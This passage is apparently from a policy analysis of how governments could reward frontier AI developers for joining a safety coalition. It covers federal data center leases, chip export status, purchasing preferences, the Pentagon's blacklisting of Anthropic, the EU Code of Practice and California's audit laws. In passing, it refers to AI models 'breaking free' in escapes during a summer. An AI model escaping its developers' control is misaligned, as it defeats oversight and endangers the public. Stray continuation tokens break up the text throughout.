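The safety terms may not have been the reason for the revocation. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "DEI and climate requirements" and did not mention security or evaluations. A safety condition can be revoked along with contested policies in the same document, so a coalition would do better to get its terms into a separate rule.

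### What a federal site requires now

The replacement, Executive Order 14318, offers more benefits and requires less in return. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), provides for loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and federal land. A data center can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or by having a sponsor that commits at least $500 million. The order sets no condition about securing or evaluating models.

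Every large project can now apply for quick permits, so reserving them for coalition members later would penalize everyone else. This makes the permits harder to use as an inducement.

The department's own terms come closer to the old security condition. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was open only to US organizations with majority domestic ownership and control. Bidders had to disclose their foreign connections and submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The department would keep reviewing security throughout the lease and could end the lease over a serious risk that the tenant couldn't sufficiently reduce. However, the general lease requirements don't oblige the tenant to let anyone evaluate a model.

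Good security, such as strong protection for model weights, would also have done little to help a bidder win. The department gave the most weight to what the government would receive for the land, such as rent, and to the bidder's finances. The security plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, which was one of the two least important factors.

Two clauses could still support a safety condition. A tenant needs the department's written approval for any sublease, so officials could ask a developer to accept testing before it moves in. This would close the gap in Biden's order. The department can also end the lease under certain conditions. The tenant then has to clear the site at its own expense, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings without paying for them.

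That second clause may be too severe to use. Officials would hesitate to shut down a data center worth tens of billions of dollars because its tenant submitted a model for testing two weeks late, and the tenant knows it. Withholding the next stage of a project is a more believable threat. The lease under negotiation at Savannah River in South Carolina is phased, so the department could approve each phase only if the tenant had kept its terms in the previous one.

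Government loans would also give officials continuing influence over a developer. The department's loan office can lend up to 80% of an energy project's eligible costs for up to 30 years, and it monitors the borrower throughout. If a $10 billion power plant qualified for an $8 billion loan, each percentage point off the interest rate would initially save $80 million a year. A rule against double benefits may restrict such loans for projects that also get federal land below the market price.

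The Oak Ridge terms indicate what the department wants, but they didn't lead to a lease there. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited and had turned to Ohio and Kentucky. The table shows the main sites' status as of the latest report.

| Site | Lead companies | Planned size of data center | Status |
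|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank's consortium, American Electric Power | 10 gigawatts | Partnership announced in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, NextEra | 1.8 gigawatts | Developer chosen in July 2026; users under discussion |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Lease negotiations since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Not settled | Proposals not accepted |

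Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describes the Ohio and Kentucky projects, and MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* describes the one in South Carolina. The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has stressed that its selection of Amentum is not a final award and that safety and security evaluations are still to come.

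None of the lead companies is a frontier developer, so the choice of tenant is the obvious time to ask for safety terms. That opportunity may already be passing. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The size and landlord match the Ohio project, but that doesn't prove it is the same site.

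### Trusted status for chip buyers

The Commerce Department tried a similar exchange with chips. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. A company based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could avoid much of this restriction by becoming a "universal validated end user". It could then build data centers in most of the world without a separate license for each shipment.

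The company had to meet security standards that included the US government's most demanding controls for unclassified cloud services. It also had to keep at least 75% of its advanced AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

This was a strong selective incentive because a country without special status could import only about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, to be shared among all its buyers. However, the conditions mostly concerned the chips' location and their protection from theft and diversion, so a company could have met them all and still released a dangerous model.

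In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted countries by placing them in a second tier. The quotas made the status worth having, but they also led many to oppose the rule, including Nvidia, which stood to lose sales.

Case-by-case approvals can still carry conditions. In November 2025 the department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. But when the department sets terms deal by deal, a developer can't know in advance which safety measures would earn it a license, so a published standard would be a better inducement.

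Export approvals also give the government no leverage over an American developer that buys chips for a data center at home. They matter more when combined with conditions on domestic sites, because they could keep a holdout from avoiding those conditions by building abroad.

### Compute zones

Arnab Datta and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, have proposed a more deliberate exchange. In "special compute zones", the federal government would help companies build clusters of at least five gigawatts quickly, using its land and its powers over permits and energy. In return, the companies would commit to strong security for the models they trained there. OpenAI proposed "AI economic zones" in January 2025, also with faster permits, but the aim was to get infrastructure built, and the proposal didn't require safety commitments in return.

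The advantages of a zone over a single lease are that every tenant would know the terms before bidding and the government could inspect several developers in one place. The government could also add a testing requirement to the security requirement, as Biden's order did.

But the federal government can't deliver everything a zone would promise. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that state regulators must approve the electricity agreement at Paducah. A local group has raised questions about the project. RAND's workshop with federal and industry participants found that local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes could together threaten an approved site. Utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike, so they couldn't move coalition members up the queue without a rule change.

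### What six months of earlier power is worth

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2025 that an AI cloud business can earn $10–12 billion a year from each gigawatt. At the midpoint of $11 billion, getting a gigawatt six months sooner brings in $5.5 billion of revenue. The developer gains less than that because it also has to pay for the data center sooner.

CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center* reports a recent ten-year lease for 60 megawatts, which suggests rent of about $1.7 billion per gigawatt a year. A Brookfield spokesman expected 70% of the $100 billion for Paducah to be spent on chips and other hardware, or about $39 billion per gigawatt. The calculation below assumes that the hardware lasts five years and that electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour.

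| One gigawatt for six months | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.5 |
| Rent | −0.8 |
| Electricity | −0.3 |
| **Gain if the chips would otherwise sit idle** | **4.4** |
| Six months' wear on the equipment | −3.9 |
| **Gain if the developer would have bought the chips later** | **0.5** |

The two results differ so much because idle chips age without earning anything. A developer that learns of the delay early enough can put off buying them and lose only the profit. Even the $0.5 billion is uncertain. Paducah's 1.8 gigawatts is its total electrical capacity, of which a little over 1.2 gigawatts is for computing. If the revenue estimate refers to computing capacity alone, the hardware costs more per gigawatt and the last line becomes a loss.

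Now suppose a developer already runs five gigawatts and earns $55 billion a year. A safety program with 200 people at $1 million each, including overheads, would cost it $0.2 billion a year. If a new model raises its revenue by a fifth, a 30-day delay costs $0.9 billion. The larger gain from early power would pay for a year of the program and four such delays, while the smaller gain would pay for the program but not for one delay.

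The delays also recur with each model, whereas the gain from opening a new site comes only once. With three major releases a year, the delays would cost $2.7 billion annually and exceed even the larger gain in less than two years. This kind of reward would fall far short of covering a one-year halt in development, which cost a firm two thirds of its profit in the earlier illustration.

The value also depends on when the power arrives. The Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, while the companies gave 2032 in their joint statement. If a developer discounts future income by 15% a year, a gain five years away is worth about half as much today. No developer would buy chips five years early and leave them idle, so the smaller gain applies to a site like this.

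Officials would therefore get more safety for their effort by helping with data centers that are nearly finished. When a building full of chips is waiting for a transformer or a permit, opening it six months sooner is worth billions of dollars, and the developer would probably accept a good deal of testing in return.

### Who can do without the offer

Developers that already own sites, chips or power would gain the least from the offer. Google designs its own AI chips, and Meta and xAI build large data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much more of their computing power, but they have joined every major safety arrangement so far. The offer would therefore appeal most to developers that don't need persuading and least to Meta, the main US holdout of 2026.

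Holdouts can also go to private suppliers. Giga Energy expects to complete its Texas site in less than eight months and open it in spring 2027, years before Paducah is ready. A holdout would need about 17 sites of that size to get a gigawatt. Spreading capacity over that many sites is inconvenient for training one very large model but adequate for serving customers. Federal land is a small part of the market, so holdouts can easily avoid a condition on it unless private landlords set a similar one.

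A more serious objection is that the reward could undo the constraint. One extra gigawatt for half a year provides as much computing as the five-gigawatt developer gets from its existing sites in about 36 days. If the developer had to wait 30 days before release in return, it could keep training during the wait and would have more computing power than before, so the coalition would have delayed the release but sped up development.

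A lease could forbid training at the site and let the tenant use it only to serve customers. That wouldn't help much, because the developer could move its customers there and train on the chips this frees up elsewhere.

Reserving part of a supply that can't grow quickly would help more. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, giving members priority moves chips from holdouts to members without adding to the total, though priority is worth nothing once everyone has it. Faster permits add computing power that would not otherwise exist yet. A coalition that mainly wants better security or testing could accept either, but one that wants to slow development should prefer priority for chips.

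### Could the suppliers set their own terms?

Nvidia, which has already signed the Accord, could announce that it will give priority to orders from developers with independent safety audits. A place near the front of the queue is valuable as long as its chips are scarce. The policy would need no new law, and it would reach even developers that own their land and power.

Nvidia has little reason to turn away holdouts. It opposed the January 2025 export rule, and a holdout it refused could buy from AMD or rent Google's chips. If Nvidia did adopt such a policy, setting the terms alone would carry less antitrust risk than agreeing on them with the five developers that signed the Accord.

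Cloud providers are in a better position to enforce terms, since they can suspend a customer that breaks them. They could ask any customer that rents enough chips to train a frontier model for proof of an outside evaluation. But the three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all develop models themselves, and two of them haven't signed the Accord. A holdout would suspect them of using safety as an excuse to inspect or delay a rival.

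Suppliers might be more willing to cooperate if careless customers were a financial risk to them. A landlord with a ten-year lease loses rent if the government shuts down its tenant's model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Brookfield and its partners are committing $100 billion to a site and were still discussing in July who would use it, so they have a financial reason to ask whether a tenant's models have been tested. But if they ask too much, they could drive tenants away and lose the rent.

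## Preference in government purchasing

A customer can usually buy from someone else, so it has more freedom than a landlord to set safety terms. Governments are large customers, so they could use their purchases to favor developers that accept safety constraints.

Governments can give preference in purchasing in three main ways. Under an eligibility rule, only developers that meet a safety requirement can bid. Under a points system, anyone can bid, but safety counts towards the score. The government can also offer faster security authorization, which a cloud service needs before federal agencies can put their data in it. FedRAMP, the federal program that handles authorization, has often taken more than a year to approve a service, so faster approval would be valuable to developers.

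An eligibility rule is the strongest of these preferences, but it can leave agencies without the best product. Points let the buyer decide how much quality or money to give up for safety. The buyer gives up little by offering faster authorization, but it doesn't help a developer that is already authorized.

### How safety points can change the winner

Suppose a holdout and a coalition member bid to supply a chatbot to a government department. The department scores each bid from 0 to 100, weighting quality at 60% and price at 40%. It then adds a safety score weighted at 10%, which lowers the weight of quality to 54% and of price to 36%.

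| | New weight | Holdout | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 54% | 90 | 88 |
| Price | 36% | 85 | 80 |
| Safety | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| **Total without safety** | | **88.0** | **84.8** |
| **Total with safety** | | **81.2** | **85.3** |

Any safety weight above about 4.4% would have changed the winner. A weight of 10% wouldn't be unusual, since the British central government gives at least that much weight to social value, such as local jobs, in its larger contracts.

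But points decide only close contests. If the holdout had led by eight points before the change, it would still have won. It could also win this contract back by cutting its price enough to earn 12 more points, which a rich developer can easily afford.

The buyer also has to decide what earns the points. If signing a pledge is enough, the preference rewards participation rather than compliance. Evidence of compliance, such as an outside audit, is a better basis and is easier to defend when a losing bidder challenges the award.

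### What US buyers ask for now

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets rules for how agencies use and buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit, before using it. M-25-22, issued the same month, covers purchasing. It protects government data, discourages dependence on one supplier and favors American products. Neither memorandum requires developers to show that their models can't help someone build a weapon.

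A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Suppliers of language models must accept terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality and provide some documentation about their models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* argues that the order created an ideological test for suppliers. The order at least sets a condition on what a model may say, which is separate from how dangerous the model is.

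OMB moved further from safety conditions in January 2026, when its memorandum M-26-05 ended a requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices. Agencies may still ask for these attestations.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, was no stricter. In August and September 2025 it announced deals for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots at $1, Google's at 47 cents per agency and xAI's at 42 cents. It also added Meta's free Llama models. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice two months earlier and had no US testing agreement, yet it got the same federal endorsement as its rivals. At about the same time, FedRAMP began prioritizing chatbots for federal workers, but it looked for features such as single sign-on and data protection.

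In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It can't have required them to have a testing agreement, since Google and xAI had none until May 2026, or to have signed the White House commitments of 2023, since xAI never did. The contracts may contain unpublished safety terms, but none of the OMB memoranda, the GSA deals or the Pentagon awards is known to have required membership of a safety coalition.

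Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described an eligibility rule that officials were considering, under which the Pentagon would safety-test any model that federal, state or local governments use. The rule would have given Meta a reason to accept tests, but the executive order issued a month later set up a voluntary framework. A bipartisan Senate bill would go only part of the way toward an eligibility rule. It would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

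The US government finds it easier to exclude suppliers by nationality than by safety practices. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would bar models tied to foreign adversaries from federal agencies, and the Commerce Department and the Navy have already blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models on government devices, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports. An official can find out in minutes where a company is based, but checking its safety practices takes experts and time.

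Britain shows how a simple safety condition can work. Since 2014, central government has required suppliers that handle certain personal data or provide certain IT services to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. The certificate covers five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and suppliers must renew it every year. A small company can get the basic version for a few hundred pounds, so the rule excludes hardly any company that is willing to comply. An equivalent for frontier models would have to be far more demanding, but it could also combine a published standard, an outside check and annual renewal.

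### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The US government's most forceful use of purchasing power against a frontier developer punished the company for a constraint. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models, called Claude, on classified government networks. In September 2025 it began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, but the talks broke down, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

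The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Anthropic's models. Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions and eventually kept only two restrictions, on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to a New York Times account cited in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions but argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

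When Anthropic kept the two limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label officials had traditionally used for foreign adversaries. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives most of the chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announce that they will remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain |
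| 3 March | Hegseth issues the formal determination; the Pentagon then orders its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| Mid-July | The Air Force tells large contractors to clear weapons and control software of Anthropic's products by 1 September |
| About a month later | The same contractors learn that they don't have to remove the products immediately |
| 27 August | A federal court in California strikes down one of two designations |
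| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse |

The courts could disagree because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith didn't fit that description. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

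The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington court decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" all describe hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes.

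The Washington judges disagreed with the California court about retaliation. They noted that the Pentagon kept doing business with Anthropic through years of its safety advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. That is good evidence that advocacy alone didn't cause the ban, but it doesn't explain as well why the Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Hegseth argued that checking each use of Claude separately would be slow and uncertain, and the judges accepted this.

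In late November, the designation under the supply-chain act was still in force, while a permanent injunction blocked the other designation. The one in force covers Pentagon work and doesn't bar Anthropic from working for the rest of the government.

### When the buyer dislikes the constraint

A purchasing preference depends on the buyer wanting developers to be constrained. The Pentagon wanted fewer constraints on its own use of AI, so for Anthropic the benefit B in the condition for joining was effectively negative.

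The case doesn't show that the government punishes safety measures in general. In May 2026, with the designation in place, Anthropic still had a renegotiated agreement to let CAISI test its models. According to OpenAI's own principles, its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The difference in treatment may come from the exact wording of the limits or from who decides whether a use breaks them. Personal hostility between Amodei and Hegseth may also have mattered.

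Still, the appeals court's reasoning could apply to other constraints. Lawyers writing in National Law Review warn that a software company might count as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer for not paying. By the same reasoning, if a coalition's members train their models to refuse some cybersecurity requests, the Pentagon could have grounds to designate all of them as risks. Testing and tighter security probably don't carry this danger, since they don't stop the government from doing anything it wants.

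A coalition could also have made Anthropic's position stronger. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and SecurityWeek noted Anthropic's absence from a list of companies with Pentagon AI deals. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. (Antitrust law might forbid such a joint refusal to sell.)

### What federal contracts are worth

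Federal AI contracts bring in little money for a large developer. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, the month its dispute became public. The Pentagon contract's full $200 million ceiling, spent in one year, would have been about 1.4% of that. Even if every dollar were profit, it would have paid for one year of the 200-person safety program in the earlier illustration, but would have covered less than a quarter of the cost of one 30-day release delay.

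The GSA deals bring in even less direct revenue. A company that sells its chatbot for $1 evidently expects to gain in other ways. For example, federal workers may get used to the product, and their agencies may later pay full price for it.

Pentagon spending on AI is much larger in total. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted over $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for the defense work of nine notable AI firms, with much higher contract ceilings. That averages about $640 million per firm, a large sum for a company that mainly sells to the military.

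The preference would therefore be decisive mostly for smaller firms. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue would accept a lot of paperwork for a $200 million contract, but it is unlikely to be at the frontier, so the coalition would gain less from its membership. Amazon and Microsoft, the main absentees from the Accord, have more at stake in federal cloud computing than in AI models. They share a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion with Google and Oracle. A preference that covered cloud contracts would be more likely to influence them, although even these contracts are small next to their total sales.

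### How far a government's choice spreads

The indirect effects can be much larger than the contract. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. If that is even roughly right, the loss is at least ten times the ceiling of the contract in dispute. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure, but the blacklisting could plausibly cause losses beyond the contract. A contractor may not use a banned product "as part of the performance of" a covered contract, and it isn't clear whether this includes uses such as accounting software. Some contractors may drop Claude entirely because that is easier than tracing every use.

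A safety preference could spread in the same way. If the Pentagon required its contractors to use only models that had passed an outside test, a holdout would risk losing the whole defense industry as a customer. Such a rule would probably do more to change the holdout's mind than a $200 million contract would.

A government contract can also reassure a developer's other customers. A bank might reasonably assume that a model approved for classified networks is secure, and a FedRAMP authorization gives other buyers a documented security review. The size of this benefit is hard to estimate. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. Investors might have valued the company even higher without the ban, but a frontier developer can evidently prosper after losing the Pentagon's endorsement.

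### Can a government refuse the best model?

Officials struggled to do without Anthropic. By late April, less than two months after it was formally designated, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new models, including Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA kept testing Mythos for defensive and offensive cyber operations. One recently departed senior official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament".

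Any purchasing preference is weaker when a holdout has the best model, because the holdout can expect the government to make an exception for it. An eligibility rule would be most believable when several developers have about equally good models, because an agency could then switch between them without losing much.

Developers do seem to worry about losing federal contracts. After the summer's escapes, the largest companies pitched the administration ideas for keeping those contracts, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The article, published on 5 August, describes the safety measures under discussion as secret, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies offered. The timing suggests that a threat to contracts can get developers to propose safety measures, although the White House had also shown in June that it could restrict their models.

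A purchasing preference would be easier to enforce than those private talks if the government published its terms and checked at each renewal that members were meeting them. A member that broke the terms would lose its next contract, and agencies would have time to find a replacement before the current contract ran out. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, and the Air Force's reversal suggests that contractors needed longer.

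## Lighter supervision and legal protection for signatories

Governments also supervise developers, and courts decide who pays when a model causes harm. A regulator or court can reward a developer for adopting a safety code or submitting to an approved auditor by treating either step as evidence of adequate care. This reward requires little from the state and is easy to withhold from developers that do neither. But lighter supervision is worth nothing to a company that nobody supervises, so the reward works only if a law already binds the holdout.

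The European Union has such a law, the AI Act. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

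The Act requires those few to test their models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from these duties. To meet them under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control over a model and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It assesses each model against the framework, normally with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

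In return, signatories get a simpler way to prove compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says they will have less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Supervision should also be more predictable, because the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It warned that other developers might receive more requests for information. Under the Act, the Commission must also consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

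The discount on fines is probably the least valuable of these. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the earlier example, with an annual turnover of $55 billion, 3% is $1.65 billion. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine, and signing would reduce that fine by a fifth. Signing would then save it about $17 million a year on average.

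Predictable supervision could save a developer much more than the discount on fines. In the same example, a 30-day delay to a new model cost $0.9 billion worldwide. If a quarter of the developer's sales are in Europe, a dispute with the AI Office that kept the model off the European market for 30 days would cost about $225 million, as much as the discount would save in 13 years.

### Who signed and who refused

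Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 22 names, and it isn't clear why it shrank. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. The list did not include Nvidia or any large Chinese developer.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). If the Commission had offered the Code as a single package, it might have lost xAI's signature on safety because of a disagreement about copyright. A safety coalition can avoid this problem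 by keeping unrelated terms out of its agreement or letting developers sign them separately.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission was offering legal certainty as a benefit of signing, but Meta thought signing would reduce it.

Meta was still bound by the Act after it refused to sign. For a company that will operate in Europe anyway, signing adds only the obligations in the Code that go beyond the law, and it makes compliance easier to prove. If Kaplan was right about the Code's scope, those extra obligations could have been substantial. Meta also had some political support for refusing, since the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported.

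Meta also lost little by waiting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers may sign at any time, so a holdout can see how strictly the AI Office treats outsiders before deciding whether to sign. A coalition could encourage developers to join early by offering its best terms only to those that join by a certain date, but it would then have less to offer the remaining holdouts.

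### Has signing made a difference since August 2026?

On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets:

- **Safety and security.** These requests asked about protection against attacks, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.
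- **Transparency and copyright.** These went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Most leading Western developers have signed the safety chapter, so the first set of formal requests probably went to some signatories. If it did, signing did not exempt them from such requests.

The second set looks more like different treatment, but the AI Office chose those companies for missing documents and a lack of contact, not for missing signatures. A non-signatory that had talked to the AI Office would not have fitted the description. Signatories may still have been less likely to receive a request, because they can stay in contact more easily through a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs.

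Arab 48 reported that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab 48 said the replies were about safety and security, which doesn't match Mondaq's account of the two sets. The requests do not imply that any company broke the law. No fine had been reported by then, so nobody could tell whether signing reduces fines.

There is no public evidence that signatories have been supervised more lightly than other developers. The benefit may also be small because non-signatories have faced little pressure so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. If the AI Office lacks the staff to question non-signatories closely, signatories gain little from a promise that they will be questioned less. Better funding for the AI Office would do more to attract holdouts than another promise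 to signatories.

### Three kinds of legal protection

A regulator can go easy on a developer, but that doesn't stop an injured person from suing. Legislatures can offer protection from lawsuits in several forms:

- A **safe harbour** is a rule that anyone who meets certain conditions will not be held liable. In its strongest form, it stops the lawsuit from going ahead at all.
- An **affirmative defence** defeats a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true, but the defendant has to prove that the defence applies.
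- A **rebuttable presumption** makes the court assume something, such as that the developer took reasonable care, until the other side produces evidence against it.

The terms overlap, because a legislature can write a safe harbour as an affirmative defence.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, uses the example of a certified AI application in a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. Suppose that, after an approved body certified the software, the developer's engineers warned in a memo that it sometimes missed pedestrians at dusk, and managers postponed the fix. The pedestrian's family has a copy of the memo and sues the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care.

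| Rule | What happens in court | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The family uses the memo to prove carelessness | The family wins |
| Safe harbour that bars lawsuits | The judge dismisses the case because the software was certified | The developer wins without a trial |
| Affirmative defence | The developer proves that the certificate was valid on the day of the accident | The developer wins despite the memo |
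| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer was careful, and the family answers with the memo | The family wins |

A presumption matters most when the accident itself is the main evidence, so it could decide the case for the developer if the family had no memo. It is still a much weaker protection than the other two, because a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

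### How California's protection disappeared

California's SB 813 originally offered an affirmative defence. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A valid certificate would have protected the developer, and anyone who used the product, against claims for injury or property damage unless their misconduct was intentional.

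The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken this protection after the Judiciary Committee objected. The next version had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which protected only developers. Later amendments removed the presumption too, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, along with its companion, AB 1405. By then it no longer included a defence or a presumption. The enacted text makes an audit that followed an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In the car example, a jury could consider both the audit and the memo, and the family would probably win.

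This gives a developer very little it didn't already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, pointed out that a company can already argue in court that it met its duty of care by following good standards.

An audit could even help someone suing the developer. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the auditor's report to describe any deficiencies the auditor found and, where appropriate, measures to address them. If a developer ignores such a recommendation and someone is then hurt, the report could be damaging evidence against it.

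The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that drawing courts' attention to audits could push companies to buy them defensively, even though they are officially voluntary. It also complained that the bill doesn't explain who "identifies" a standard or how. The Alliance wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted law provides only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, so a lawyer might still try to use a missing audit as evidence.

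### What an approved auditor must check

California's two laws create two kinds of approved auditor. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the state. An auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks can also apply to become an independent verification organization. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria, so no developer can use such an organization yet.

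A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The auditor's report must cover:

- the audit's scope, results and supporting documents
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, where these fall within the scope
- anything the auditor could not examine, including gaps in the access it received

Neither law lists dangers to test for. An audit could check that a developer follows its published safety framework, which California already requires of large frontier developers, without finding out whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The independent verification organizations are supposed to have the skills to find that out, but the law doesn't require them to try in any particular audit.

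Under the independence rules, the fee for a verification organization's assessment cannot depend on the result. A registered auditor cannot review its own work or assign anyone who, as the company's employee, had a major role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond. But developers have no state certificate that could be revoked, because the laws provide for approving auditors, not models.

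### Does protection make developers careless?

The Judiciary Committee's main objection to the original bill was that a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. A company that used the model would even have a reason not to look, because knowing about a danger might make its misconduct seem intentional. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win customers.

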